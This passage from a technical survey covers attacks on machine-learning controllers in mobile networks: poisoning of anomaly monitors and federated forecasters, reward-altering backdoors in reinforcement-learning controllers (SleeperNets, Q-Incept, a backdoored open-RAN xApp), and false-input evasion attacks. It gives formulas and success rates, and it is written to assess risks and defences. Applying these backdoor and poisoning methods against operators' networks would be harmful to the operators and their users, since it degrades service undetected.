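The monitor used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across all links. It raised an alarm when traffic departed from those patterns, and it retrained every week. The attacker wanted to flood one path through the network without setting off the alarm. The attacker first sent junk traffic along that path in irregular amounts, so that the monitor learned to treat large swings there as normal.

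In an earlier paper by the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), 10% more traffic on the poisoned links raised the share of floods that the monitor missed from 4% to 24%. In *ANTIDOTE*, an attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link raised that share to 38% with the same increase in traffic. No real attacker would know that much, but Rubinstein and colleagues included the case to find the limits of the method.

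Another experiment tested a slower attack, in which the junk traffic grows over several weeks. Each week, the monitor discards the readings it has flagged as abnormal and retrains on the rest. A small increase is not flagged, so the next model tolerates slightly more. This attack hid floods as effectively as the one-week attack, with far less junk traffic.

The evidence for the slow attack comes from synthetic weeks of traffic modelled on Abilene's. The real records changed so much over six months that the monitor did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. An operator who retrains a capacity forecaster would face the same difficulty, because gradual poisoning can look like ordinary growth.

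The junk traffic in this attack is real and the routers count it correctly, so checking the accuracy of telemetry would not stop it. An outsider may be able to send such traffic without access to the operator's data store. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test the method on a capacity forecaster. If it worked on one, the likely result would be over-provisioning, because an attacker who can only add traffic would raise the model's forecasts.

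The defence replaced variance, which a few extreme readings can inflate, with a measure of spread based on medians. Poisoning then had little effect on the patterns the monitor learned.

### When sites train one model together

Zheng and Li also attacked federated training. In each of 100 rounds, the server sends the current forecaster to 10 of the 100 cells, chosen at random. Each cell trains it on local records and returns an update, the changes to the forecaster's weights. The server averages the ten updates and applies the result to the forecaster.

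A plain average does not limit the size of an update. If one of the ten cells multiplies its update by 1,000, the shared model moves about 100 times as far as in a normal round. The malicious cells in this experiment started from the reverse of the previous round's change, adjusted it to increase the error on their own data, and then magnified it. The mean squared error on Milan internet traffic rose from 0.11 to about 35 million.

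Forecasts that bad are useless to the operator but easy to notice. A simple rule that rejects forecasts above a link's physical capacity would catch many of them. Smaller distortions that pass such checks are more dangerous.

Zheng and Li then replaced the plain average with three more robust methods. One takes the median of each weight across the ten updates. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values of each weight before averaging. Multi-Krum keeps only the updates closest to their neighbours. On their own, all three failed, with errors on Milan internet traffic between 3.8 million and 800 million.

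The defenses failed because the server picked ten cells at random each round. With 20 malicious cells in 100, a group contains two on average, but about a third of rounds include three or more, which is too many for the trimmed mean. Only about 2.5% of rounds include five or more, but the chance of at least one such round in 100 exceeds 90%. When updates can be any size, one such round can ruin the model.

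The robust methods worked much better once the server also limited the size of updates, because the malicious cells then had to send smaller updates to get through. The server based the limit on the median update size in each round. It had to allow updates up to 40 times the median because honest updates also vary widely in size.

| Federated training on Milan records | Internet: mean squared error | Calls: mean squared error |
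|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.110 | 0.078 |
| Attack, size limit only | 0.156 | 0.341 |
| Attack, size limit and Multi-Krum | 0.116 | 0.082 |

For Milan calls, the size limit alone left the error more than four times as high as without an attack, and adding Multi-Krum removed almost all of that increase. For Trentino texts, however, adding any of the robust methods raised the error from 3.14 with the size limit alone to between 3.83 and 4.27. Zheng and Li suggest that these methods discarded useful information from honest cells. An operator whose sites differ a lot, such as city centres and ski resorts, would face the same problem.

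### Fake base stations

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, considered it unrealistic for an attacker to take over many real base stations. In their attack, the attacker adds fake ones to the training instead. A fake station needs no traffic data. In each round, it receives the shared model's weights $\theta_t$ and returns

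$$\theta_{\text{fake}} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is a poor model, such as the untrained one from the start of the process. With $\eta = 1$, the fake station would simply return the poor model. The main tests started with $\eta = 10$, which overshoots it tenfold and pulls the shared model back towards its untrained state.

The tests used 100 base stations from the same Milan internet records, so they don't show whether the findings hold for another operator's traffic. When the server used the median of each weight, 10% fake stations raised the forecaster's mean squared error only from 0.086 to 0.104. At 20%, the error went past 100, the highest value the study reports.

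As with absolute loss, the median shifts only slightly when 20% of the values are false and all lie on one side. But the fake stations push in the same direction every round, which probably explains the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated Zheng and Li's attack, and it barely affected the median, which had an error of 0.095. In the original experiment, the same attack had pushed the error into the millions. The difference is probably because all stations take part in every round of the later design, so the malicious share in a round never exceeds the malicious share of all stations. Choosing a small random group for each round reduces communication but sometimes gives attackers a majority.

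The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose treats each weight separately, discards values outside a range set by their spread, and gives more influence to those near the mean. Against five earlier attacks, it kept the error at the level measured without an attack. Against the fake stations, it only limited the damage, with a mean squared error of 27.5 and a mean absolute error of 72.4. These two figures cannot both be right, because a mean squared error is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. Several other results for attacked models have the same fault. The results are therefore better evidence of which defences failed than of how large the errors were.

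The attack also requires the training server to accept updates from stations that the operator never installed. A transmitter that deceives phones over the air would not have the credentials to submit such updates. In a core network that authenticates every participant, an attacker would need a stolen identity or a legitimate role. 3GPP specifies a version of federated learning that admits outside applications, which could provide such a role.

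### Tests in an emulated core and a private 5G network

Ben Saad, Brik and Ksentini, in *Toward Securing Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks in Zero Touch B5G networks*, worked closer to the core network, but generated their own data instead of using an operator's records. They ran open-source 5G software with ten slices, each with its own copy of the core function that registers phones. Emulated phones sent up to 560 registration requests per second. The slices jointly trained an MLP to predict how long registration would take from the number of requests and the memory and processing power available and in use.

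The malicious slices trained on false records, such as ones showing short delays under heavy load. One malicious slice out of ten raised the shared model's error, and three raised it further. An operator could use such forecasts to decide when a core function needs more processors. Forecasts of falsely short delays would then lead the operator to under-provision the core, though the experiment tested only the forecasts.

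The researchers' system looks for malicious slices by selecting one slice as trusted, reducing all ten updates to points on a plane, and grouping the points. It accepts the updates in the trusted slice's group and rejects the others. This method detected even a single slice with false data. When malicious slices sent random models instead, one version of the method failed to separate them clearly and another did better. If the system selected a malicious slice as the trusted one, it would reject the honest majority, so a second model chooses the trusted slice by reputation to make this less likely.

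In a private industrial 5G network, the damage looked much smaller. Paracha, Baiyekusi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multiclass Data Poisoning within an Industrial 5G Private Network*, compared four types of model with 10%, 15% and 20% of the data poisoned. At 20%, performance fell by about 6–7% for support vector machines, random forests and decision trees, and by 2% for neural networks. The researchers still concluded that all four types made the network less stable instead of optimising it.

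The 2% figure should not reassure an operator who relies on forecasts, because the word "multiclass" in the title suggests that these models sort inputs into categories. Any bias in the training data can shift a forecast, while a classifier's output changes only when an input crosses a boundary. The damage also depends on how an attacker chooses the false data, as Zheng and Li's comparison with random changes showed.

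Other recent work on poisoning concerns the RAN. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) covers jointly trained models that switch cells off to save energy. It warns that an attack on one site's model can spread to the others, and that benign models differ so much that a malicious one is hard to recognise. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) focuses on poisoning in open RAN systems because their large volumes of data give attackers many chances to insert altered samples. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also describe their attack on a traffic forecaster as poisoning, but they compute it against an already trained model, which makes it closer to evasion.

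Researchers have less data for the NWDAF, the core's own analytics function. Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues describe the standardised collection of network data as underdeveloped, and they had to build the UPF's reporting service themselves. This may be one reason studies of poisoned forecasts have relied on Telecom Italia's old records.

### From forecast error to missing capacity

A bad forecast affects users only if it changes how much capacity they get. The effect depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low, how much margin the operator adds, and when the error occurs. Mean squared error doesn't account for any of these factors. If demand is 6 Gbit/s, forecasts of 5 and 7 Gbit/s have the same squared error, but only the forecast of 5 can leave the link short of capacity.

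The cost function of Bega and colleagues can be used to estimate the consequences of forecast errors. The best allocation depends on the function's shortage cost, $\beta$, and its price for unused capacity, $\gamma$, only through their ratio, $\alpha = \beta/\gamma$. Bega and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 for a datacentre in the core, where a shortage affects many users and spare capacity is relatively cheap, and to 0.5 close to the radio equipment, where a shortage affects fewer users and capacity is expensive.

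This example uses Zheng and Li's errors for Milan internet traffic. It assumes that one unit of traffic needs one unit of capacity, that errors follow a normal distribution, and that the operator reserves the forecast plus a fixed margin. With $\alpha = 3$, the lowest-cost margin for the clean forecaster is 0.54 units. The table shows the costs, in units of unused capacity, when the operator keeps that margin but the clean forecaster is replaced with each of three poisoned ones, all with the same mean squared error.

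| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Intervals with a shortage | Average unused capacity | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.108 | 5% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Poisoned, with larger errors in both directions | 0.368 | 19% | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Poisoned, 0.51 too low on average | 0.368 | 46% | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| Poisoned, 0.51 too high on average | 0.368 | 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The same forecast error can thus mean a shortage almost half the time or almost never. Zheng and Li's attack tried to increase the error in either direction, and their results don't show which row is closest to what happened. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a service would try to make the forecast too low.

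Near the radio equipment, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the order of the costs reverses. The margin with the lowest cost falls to about 0.08, and the clean forecaster has a cost of 0.38. The forecast that is too high has a cost of 0.61, compared with 0.47 for the one that is too low, even though the low forecast causes a shortage in 91% of intervals. Shortages add so little to the cost under this setting that the clean forecaster already allows them 41% of the time. An operator who monitored only the cost would see a moderate increase while users had too little capacity nearly all day.

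Combining traffic from many base stations in the core also changes the relative size of forecast errors. If the errors at 100 similar cells are independent, their total grows about tenfold while the traffic grows a hundredfold, so the relative error falls unless the forecasts share a bias in the same direction. One poisoned model that serves all the cells could easily produce such a bias, but the average squared error per cell doesn't distinguish it from errors that cancel out. Results from the RAN could therefore exaggerate or understate the harm in the core.

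The thresholds in the previous section suggest that a forecaster trained on Bega and colleagues' cost function would respond to false data differently from one trained on squared error. This comparison rests only on calculation, because Bega and colleagues did not test attacks and Zheng and Li did not measure allocations.

In a working network, a forecast that is too low could also reinforce itself through the capped traffic readings described earlier, or an engineer might notice the shortage on the first evening and override the forecast. An experiment on recorded data can't show which would happen, because the recorded traffic stays the same whatever the model predicts.

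## Experiments with backdoored resource controllers in an emulated network

Unlike recorded traffic, an emulated network responds to its controller. It runs real network software over imitation links or radio channels, so a bad allocation causes real queues and lost throughput. Researchers have tested a backdoored resource controller this way, but in the radio access network rather than the core or backhaul. They borrowed their attacks from earlier experiments with video games, simulated robots and simulated cars.

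### How altered rewards plant a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning controller by adding a trigger to the states in a small share of the training steps and changing the rewards for those steps to favour one target action. The attacker leaves the other steps unchanged, so the controller still learns its intended task.

The altered reward has to outweigh whatever the controller would earn later by acting differently. Suppose a controller chooses between two backhaul paths, and the attacker wants it to pick the faulty one whenever the trigger appears. The good path earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while the faulty path drops the connection and earns nothing more. Training usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later rewards from the good path add up to $0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 99$.

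TrojDRL, one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, uses fixed rewards. In a triggered state, the target action earns +1 and any other action earns −1. Here that would make the faulty path worth 1 and the good path worth −1 + 99 = 98, so the backdoor would fail. The attacker would need to increase the size of both fixed rewards to more than 49.5, and would have to know enough about the task to calculate that threshold.

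Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that fixed rewards cannot work for every task, whatever their size or the poisoning rate. In one task they construct, the action the attacker doesn't want leads to further triggered states, where the model can collect the bonus repeatedly. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it makes both actions more attractive. In a second task, the backdoor spoils normal behaviour. A slow route to the goal has more steps at which a bonus might appear, so the model learns to take the slow route even without the trigger. This happens once the discount factor exceeds one minus the poisoning rate.

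Their own attack, SleeperNets, waits until an episode (one complete run of the task) has finished. The attacker can then see which rewards followed each step and cancel them out. In simplified form, the new reward for a triggered step is

$$r'_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The first term is 1 if the model took the target action $a^{+}$ and 0 otherwise. $V(s_{t+1})$ is the expected total discounted reward from the next state onwards. In the example, the good path now gets an immediate reward of −99, which cancels the 99 that follows, and the faulty path gets 1. The target action therefore has a total reward of 1 and the alternative has 0, however valuable the alternative was before. A second correction, to the previous step's reward, stops the change from affecting the value of clean states.

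Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under these rewards, a policy is optimal in triggered states exactly when it always takes the target action there, and optimal in clean states exactly when it would have been optimal without the attack. Training that finds an optimal policy would therefore install the backdoor and preserve normal performance. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows $V$ exactly. In practice, the attack estimates $V$ from the finished episode, and training only approaches an optimal policy.

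In six simulated tasks, including driving, robot navigation and trading bitcoin, SleeperNets had an average success rate of 100% with at most 0.5% of the training steps poisoned. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 57% to almost 100%. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found a weakness in fixed rewards, which TrojDRL uses. It tested them on 38 backdoors across six other tasks, and no single value worked for all of them. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also planted backdoors by poisoning rewards. The trigger cut the performance of two simulated walking robots by 82% and 71%, but without it they lost less than 5%.

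### Smaller and less conspicuous changes

A reward of −99 is easy to spot in a task where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs also limit rewards to a set range. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that this limit often defeats both TrojDRL and SleeperNets. With the limit, the faulty path in the example could earn at most 1, compared with 99 for the good one. The limit would suit the UPF-selection policy of Soliman and colleagues because its rewards always lie between −1 and 1.

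Q-Incept gets around the limit on rewards by falsifying the record of the controller's actions. It looks for steps where the controller chose a good action and earned high rewards afterwards, then writes the trigger into the stored state and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the training data, the controller now appears to have chosen the faulty path when the trigger was present and earned the 99 that actually came from the good path. Adding the largest permitted reward makes the target action appear to be worth 100.

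With limits on rewards, Q-Incept reached 100% success in five of seven tasks. The task closest to telecommunications, a simulated exercise in defending a computer network, was one of the two exceptions. On that task, Q-Incept succeeded on 93% of triggered inputs at a poisoning rate of 1% but only 31% at 0.5%, while TrojDRL and SleeperNets stayed below 6%. When the researchers poisoned the data without replacing actions, Q-Incept's success on this task fell below 5%. An attacker therefore needs to alter stored actions as well as measurements. An operator that trains from logs may keep both in the same data store.

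An attacker can also poison fewer steps by choosing them carefully. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues rank states by how much future reward the target action would lose and poison only those near the top. They also tailor the trigger to each state so that the model learns it more easily. Together, these methods reduced the poisoning rate to 0.003% of training steps, but the attacker needs a simulator of the task to estimate the losses. When Rathbun and colleagues tested BadRL with a fixed, hand-made trigger instead, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.2% to 99%.

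Poisoning rates as low as 0.003% reflect how long these models train. Soliman and colleagues trained their UPF policy for five million steps, and 0.003% of those would be 150 steps. In two months of five-minute readings from one backhaul link, 0.003% would be about half a sample.

### Implants added after training

All of these attacks need access to the training process. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) wrote a backdoor directly into trained models, without using any training data. Their method, InfrectroRL, converts one unit in each layer into part of a switch. The first unit responds only to the trigger, and the later ones amplify its signal until it forces the target action. The switch is a larger version of the hand-built backdoor in the two-input network described earlier.

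In six Atari games, the altered models took the target action on more than 99% of triggered inputs and kept at least 85% of their normal performance. Two existing defences failed to remove the backdoor in the three games where the researchers tried them. An attacker could upload such a model to a public repository under a name similar to the original's.

The method should be harder to hide in a small controller because it overwrites units that the model was using. One unit is 0.4% of a 256-unit layer but 12.5% of an eight-unit layer. Vyas and colleagues tested only image-based game players, so their results don't show how much accuracy a small traffic forecaster would lose.

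Their second attack, TrojanentRL, tampers with the software that stores experience during training. Every model trained with that software acquires the backdoor, including models trained from scratch on clean data. The attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 100% across the same games. Vyas and colleagues argue that it would survive any defence that relies on retraining if the operator reuses the compromised software, but they did not test it against such defences.

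A purchased model might also corrupt the models around it. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack on systems in which several models learn together. The attacker supplies one model, already trained, which can affect the victim model only through its actions. During the victim's training, these actions make the attacker's chosen behaviour rewarding for the victim, and a particular sequence of actions later triggers that behaviour. A similar attack is conceivable where controllers from different vendors share links. The operator could then inspect its own training data and software and find nothing wrong.

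### A backdoored slice controller in the RAN

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) applied TrojDRL and SleeperNets to mobile networks. They built MalO-RAN, a test framework for open RAN. In open RAN, base stations from different suppliers connect to a common software controller. Operators can install third-party applications, called xApps, on this controller. An xApp reads measurements from the base stations and sends back commands every 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

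The xApp in the experiment divided a base station's capacity among three slices, one each for broadband traffic, connected devices and applications that need short delays. The base station had 50 resource blocks, the units in which it allocates radio spectrum, and the xApp chose among 21 ways to divide them. Its reward rose with the share of requested blocks that users received. The policy was an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units.

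The training data came from Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios exchange signals while hardware imitates the effects of distance and obstacles. The dataset's 35.5 million observations, from 73 hours of operation with seven base stations, included throughput, queue lengths and the number of connected users. An earlier version of the controller compressed these measurements before using them. Lacava and colleagues removed the compression to trace the effect of each altered measurement, so they attacked a simpler controller than the original.

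The attacker in these tests controls the whole training process, as a vendor would before offering an xApp on a marketplace. The target action gives the broadband slice three blocks, the smallest allocation available, which a competitor of that slice's customer might want. To trigger the backdoor later, someone has to alter the measurements in transit from the base station to the xApp or in the database that xApps share.

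Lacava and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One used measurements within the normal range whose exact values never appeared in the clean data. The other used physically impossible measurements. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over several sizes of reward change.

| Poisoning rate | SleeperNets, trigger within normal range | SleeperNets, impossible trigger | TrojDRL, either trigger |
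|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 3% | below 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 91% | below 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% | below 1% |
| 25% | 1% | 2% | below 1% |

The type of trigger barely affected the success rate, but it would matter to an operator because a simple range check would reject the impossible measurements and accept the others.

TrojDRL left no visible backdoor. The controllers it poisoned chose the target action less often than random choice among the 21 actions would, which is about 5% of the time. Lacava and colleagues attribute the failure to fixed rewards that cannot adapt to different states, in line with the theory. The size of the rewards may also have contributed. They tested fixed changes of 0.1 to 0.5, and SleeperNets generally altered rewards by more than TrojDRL did. In the earlier driving task, TrojDRL needed a fixed reward of 40 to reach a 57% success rate. The experiment therefore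 doesn't rule out that TrojDRL would work on this controller with larger changes.

### Why more poisoning made the attack fail

The collapse at a poisoning rate of 25% is harder to explain, and Lacava and colleagues offer two possible reasons. With so many altered samples, the triggered measurements may no longer have been consistently related to the reward, so training would have given them little weight. Alternatively, the altered rewards may have dominated training from the start and led the controller to choose the target action for every input. SleeperNets pauses poisoning whenever its success rate is high enough, which would have left fewer poisoned samples over the rest of a short training run.

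The second explanation fits the 1% success rate poorly, because a controller that always chose the target action would also choose it on triggered inputs, giving a rate near 100%. The explanation could still hold if the attack paused early and training on clean samples then removed the behaviour, but the final success rates aren't enough to confirm this.

Similar problems appeared in other experiments. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began poisoning the data at the first step of training in a simulated walking task. The model learned the backdoor quickly but never learned to walk. When Rathbun and colleagues limited the rewards in the game Frogger, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.3% cut the success rate of the SleeperNets attack from 46% to zero.

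An operator should not count on attackers making this mistake, because a vendor who controls training can measure the success rate before selling the model and would go back to 1%. The collapse matters more for an attacker who can only feed false data into someone else's training and never sees the result.

### Ninety percent fewer blocks for one phone

Lacava and colleagues then installed a poisoned xApp on a live network in Colosseum. They chose a version trained with SleeperNets at a 10% poisoning rate, using the trigger that stayed within the normal range. One phone in the broadband slice downloaded data from the base station. For about 21 seconds the xApp followed the phone's demand and allocated around 30 blocks on average, so a short acceptance test would have found nothing unusual.

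When the trigger appeared, the allocation dropped to three blocks and the phone's throughput fell by 87% on average. The allocation occasionally jumped back up, because about 9% of the triggered inputs failed to activate the backdoor. Although the link was overloaded, the amount of data queued for the phone fell by half, because the download used a protocol that slows down when it detects congestion. An operator who watched only for growing queues could have missed the attack.

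The 87% is the drop in throughput for a single phone in the only slice under attack, although Lacava and colleagues describe it as a loss of network performance. The size of the drop also follows largely from the choice of target action. Going from 30 blocks to three is a 90% cut, so a drop of roughly 87% would be expected without any further effects. An equally successful backdoor with a target action of 15 blocks would have produced a much smaller drop.

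The live test shows that a backdoor planted with recorded data can survive the move to running network software and change real allocations within seconds. The results do not show whether users in the other two slices would have gained from the freed blocks, or how a crowded cell would behave, where many phones compete and the xApp's decisions change the measurements it receives next.

### Poisoned agents in software-defined networks

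Two older experiments took place in networks of switches and cables, which resemble the core and backhaul more than a RAN does. In a software-defined network, one central program configures all the switches. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes models trained to protect such a network from an intruder. Neither experiment involved a backdoor, because the damage did not depend on a trigger.

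The emulated network had 32 nodes and 48 links. At each step, the model's input showed which nodes the intruder had compromised and which links were on. The model could isolate a node, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing. Two models, trained on clean data with different algorithms, kept 21 and 20 nodes, respectively, safe and connected to the server.

The researchers first reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing the ones that would increase the training error most. This delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the models still learned the best actions. They then falsified the states instead. At each training step, the attacker reported one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy. The average number of nodes saved fell to 3.3 and 4.9.

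In that second attack, the attacker could alter every training step and choose any two nodes each time, so a poisoning rate of 1% greatly understates the attacker's access. The attacker did less damage with only a few nodes to choose from, but the models still saved fewer than half the nodes on average. False states designed on a substitute model worked almost as well as those designed on the real one.

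A follow-up study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), used 100 nodes and an attacker who could see only about a third or half of them. The attack still worked, and it was more effective when the attacker could see more nodes. In the strongest version of the attack, the intruder captured the critical server in almost every run. A defence that tried to reverse the false readings reduced this to less than 30% of runs on average.

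These models isolated compromised machines and did not allocate capacity, so their losses cannot be converted into lost bandwidth. The contrast between false rewards and false states is still useful for resource controllers, where the two are hard to separate. Soliman and colleagues calculate their reward from a server's power use, delay and traffic, which are also inputs to the policy. If a similar controller trained on live telemetry, an attacker who reported all three as zero would falsify both the state and the reward, without needing separate access to the rewards. In the earlier example, this would raise the reward from 0.64 to 1.

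### How much carries over to the core and backhaul

None of the backdoor experiments described here attacked a core or backhaul controller. The argument that those controllers face a similar risk depends on how closely they resemble the slice controller in MalO-RAN.

The UPF-selection policy of Soliman and colleagues is similar to the resource controller. Both take a list of network measurements as input and have two hidden layers, but the UPF-selection policy has 256 units per layer instead of 64 and chooses among 12 servers rather than 21 allocations. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in models with this kind of numerical input across nine simulated control tasks, with success rates above 97% in several of them, so using a short list of numbers as input does not seem to prevent a backdoor.

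A vendor who trains a UPF-selection policy could also have much the same role as the attacker in MalO-RAN, since both control the data, rewards and software. The backdoor might even spread further in the core, through the model copies in Jeon and Pack's design.

Many core and backhaul controllers, however, combine a forecast with a fixed rule instead of using reinforcement learning. To plant a backdoor in a forecaster, an attacker would pair inputs containing the trigger with false future loads, and there would be no rewards to adjust. MalO-RAN offers no evidence on how many of these samples the attacker would need.

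Even for a policy, the ranking of attacks could change. SleeperNets has an advantage because an action can affect rewards far into the future. If placing one session barely changes the options for the next, later rewards are nearly the same whichever server the policy picks, so they have little effect on the choice. A small fixed reward might then be enough to implant the backdoor. TrojDRL's failure in the RAN is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in UPF selection.

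Core and backhaul controllers also tend to make decisions less often than those in the RAN. The forecaster of Bega and colleagues works in five-minute intervals, while an xApp can act several times a second. At a 91% success rate, a trigger held for an hour would take effect in about 11 of 12 decisions, and each success would last far longer than in the RAN. An engineer would also have more time to notice and intervene. Less frequent measurements also produce less training data. Poisoning 1% of two months of five-minute readings would affect only about 173 samples, and it is unclear whether that would be enough for a backdoor.

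Traffic totals are harder for outsiders to manipulate than measurements from a single base station. An attacker with a few phones might noticeably change the user count or queue length at one station. But in a total over 470 base stations, like those in the study by Bega and colleagues, doubling the traffic of one average station would raise the figure by only 0.2%. Aggregation helps an attacker who can edit the total itself, because they can falsify one number instead of the data from hundreds of stations.

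Lacava and colleagues did not test an attacker who can alter only the training data. They considered this attack unlikely in practice because open RAN rules require models to train offline before deployment. It may be more likely in the core, where 3GPP's specifications provide for retraining on data that the NWDAF collects from many other functions. An attacker who could alter only that data would have less control than the one in MalO-RAN, and might be unable to change recorded actions or check whether the model had learned the backdoor.

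The vendor scenario is the part of MalO-RAN most likely to apply to the core and backhaul, because it depends least on radio equipment. The 90% success rate and the 87% loss come from one slice controller and one phone, so they don't provide a sound basis for estimating risk in a core network.

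## Experiments with false inputs to trained forecasters and routing controllers

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger reaches the model as an input, so an attacker who plants one must also be able to influence what the controller measures. Evasion experiments show who can influence those measurements and how much access they need. They are also relevant to data poisoning, because false inputs can end up in later training data. The experiments below range from analytics in the mobile core to internet routing and the RAN, and two of them targeted systems with no trained model.

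### Subscribers who seem to jump across a city

The NWDAF, the core's analytics function, can predict which base station a phone will use next and for how long, so the network can prepare a UPF or an edge server before the phone arrives. In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues attacked such models in a simulator made by Ericsson. The simulator moved 10,000 subscribers of each type, such as commuters and taxi drivers, among base stations laid out like those of the Indian operator Airtel. The models trained on four days of movement and predicted the fifth. Their predictions were right 75.2% of the time for commuters, but only 44.8% for taxi drivers and 37.6% for street vendors.

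The attacker uses cloned SIM cards to give two devices the same identity and leaves them near different base stations. The devices take turns connecting, so the network records one subscriber who jumps back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel. With 100 devices, accuracy on the commuter data fell from 75% to 40%.

The model's predictions for genuine subscribers were as good as before. Average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 40% because it now included the attacker's own movements, which the model predicted poorly. To cause that drop, those movements must have made up at least 47% of all events, even though the attacker had only one device for every 100 subscribers. Jumping devices connect far more often than commuters do. In the full dataset, 200 of them produced 142,560 records, while all 10,000 commuters produced 110,811. When the simulated attacker instead carried a batch of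 phones along an ordinary route, accuracy hardly changed.

The immediate harm is therefore small. The core might reserve some edge capacity for a subscriber who isn't coming. Al Atiiq and colleagues worry more about the operator's response. An operator who sees accuracy collapse may conclude that people have changed how they move, and retrain the model on data that comes largely from the attacker. The researchers did not test this retraining, but they found that a simple clustering method could separate the attacker's records, which had unusually regular timing, from genuine ones. Calculating accuracy per subscriber instead of per event would also help, because 100 extra devices could then lower the average by less than one percentage point.

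### Attacking a capacity forecast as it runs

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil attacked forecasts that set capacity directly, whereas mobility predictions affect it only indirectly. They simplified DeepCog, Bega and colleagues' forecaster, so that each cell had its own model, which took the last six traffic readings and output the capacity to reserve for the next interval. They used a version of the cost function described earlier, with a penalty of about 1 for any shortage. The traffic came from 25 cells in Telecom Italia's Milan records and 30 5G cells in a dataset that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) released in 2024. All of this data describes the RAN, whereas a forecaster in the core would receive totals over many cells.

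Evasion experiments on recorded data often let the attacker rewrite the whole input, knowing exactly what happened next. On a live network, past readings are fixed, the next interval's traffic is unknown, and each altered reading stays in the model's input for six forecasts. The attacker in this study could change only the current reading, by 5% or 10% of the cell's peak traffic in the main tests. At each interval, the attacker estimates the next load, runs the model with the reading raised, lowered and unchanged, and picks the option that would cost the operator most.

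An attacker can do much of this without breaking into the operator's systems. They can estimate a cell's load from unencrypted radio control messages, add traffic with ordinary devices, and reduce traffic by switching off devices that normally transmit constantly. Querying the model is harder, so an outsider would probably have to train a copy on observed traffic, which might make the attack less effective.

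With changes of 10% and good estimates of the next load, the average cost in Milan rose from 0.13 to 0.31, and the share of intervals with a shortage rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. On the ITU data, the cost rose from 0.13 to 0.23 and the share of intervals with a shortage from 2.3% to 4.4%. The attack also increased over-provisioning, because the attacker could still waste the operator's capacity when it could not cause a shortage. The effect was strongest on the next forecast and weakened over the five after that.

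The attacker's estimates were the true future values with random errors added, which made them about as accurate as published forecasters. An attacker with a worse forecaster would do less damage. With perfect knowledge of the future, the attacker raised the cost in Milan to about three times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times using the estimates, so experiments that assume perfect knowledge exaggerate the threat.

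Milan had more shortages mainly because its forecasts were only just above real demand. The attack shifted the forecasts by similar amounts on both datasets, 21% in Milan and 17% for the ITU cells, but the ITU forecasts left more spare capacity. This suggests that the core is vulnerable, since Bega and colleagues found the smallest margins there. But core totals are hard to shift from outside, as noted earlier, so an attacker with a few phones is a more realistic threat to a forecaster for one cell, or for a backhaul link that serves very few cells.

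### Five percent of the traffic, half of the sample

A large volume of traffic does not protect a controller that looks at only a small sample of it. Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* with Blink, a system that quickly reroutes internet traffic around failures. Blink reacts to data but contains no trained model, and the experiment did not involve a mobile network. However, an operator with several backhaul routes might want a similar system.

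For each block of destination addresses, Blink watches 64 flows, which are streams of packets between two endpoints. Senders retransmit packets that seem to have gone missing. If half of the watched flows do so, Blink infers that the path has failed and switches to another. When a watched flow ends or pauses for two seconds, Blink replaces it. The attacker's flows never pause, so once Blink has picked one, it stays in the sample. If a share $q$ of the flows is malicious and a legitimate flow remains in the sample for $t_R$ seconds on average, the chance that the attacker holds a given place after $t$ seconds is

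$$p = 1 - (1-q)^{t/t_R}$$

In an emulated network with 2,000 legitimate flows, 105 malicious ones and $t_R = 8.37$ seconds, the attacker held half of the sample after roughly 200 seconds. Blink clears its sample only every 8.5 minutes, so the attacker has plenty of time to act. The timing is less certain than the mechanism, because the formula gives about 108 seconds to reach half of the sample with these values, while Meier and colleagues report an average of 172 seconds.

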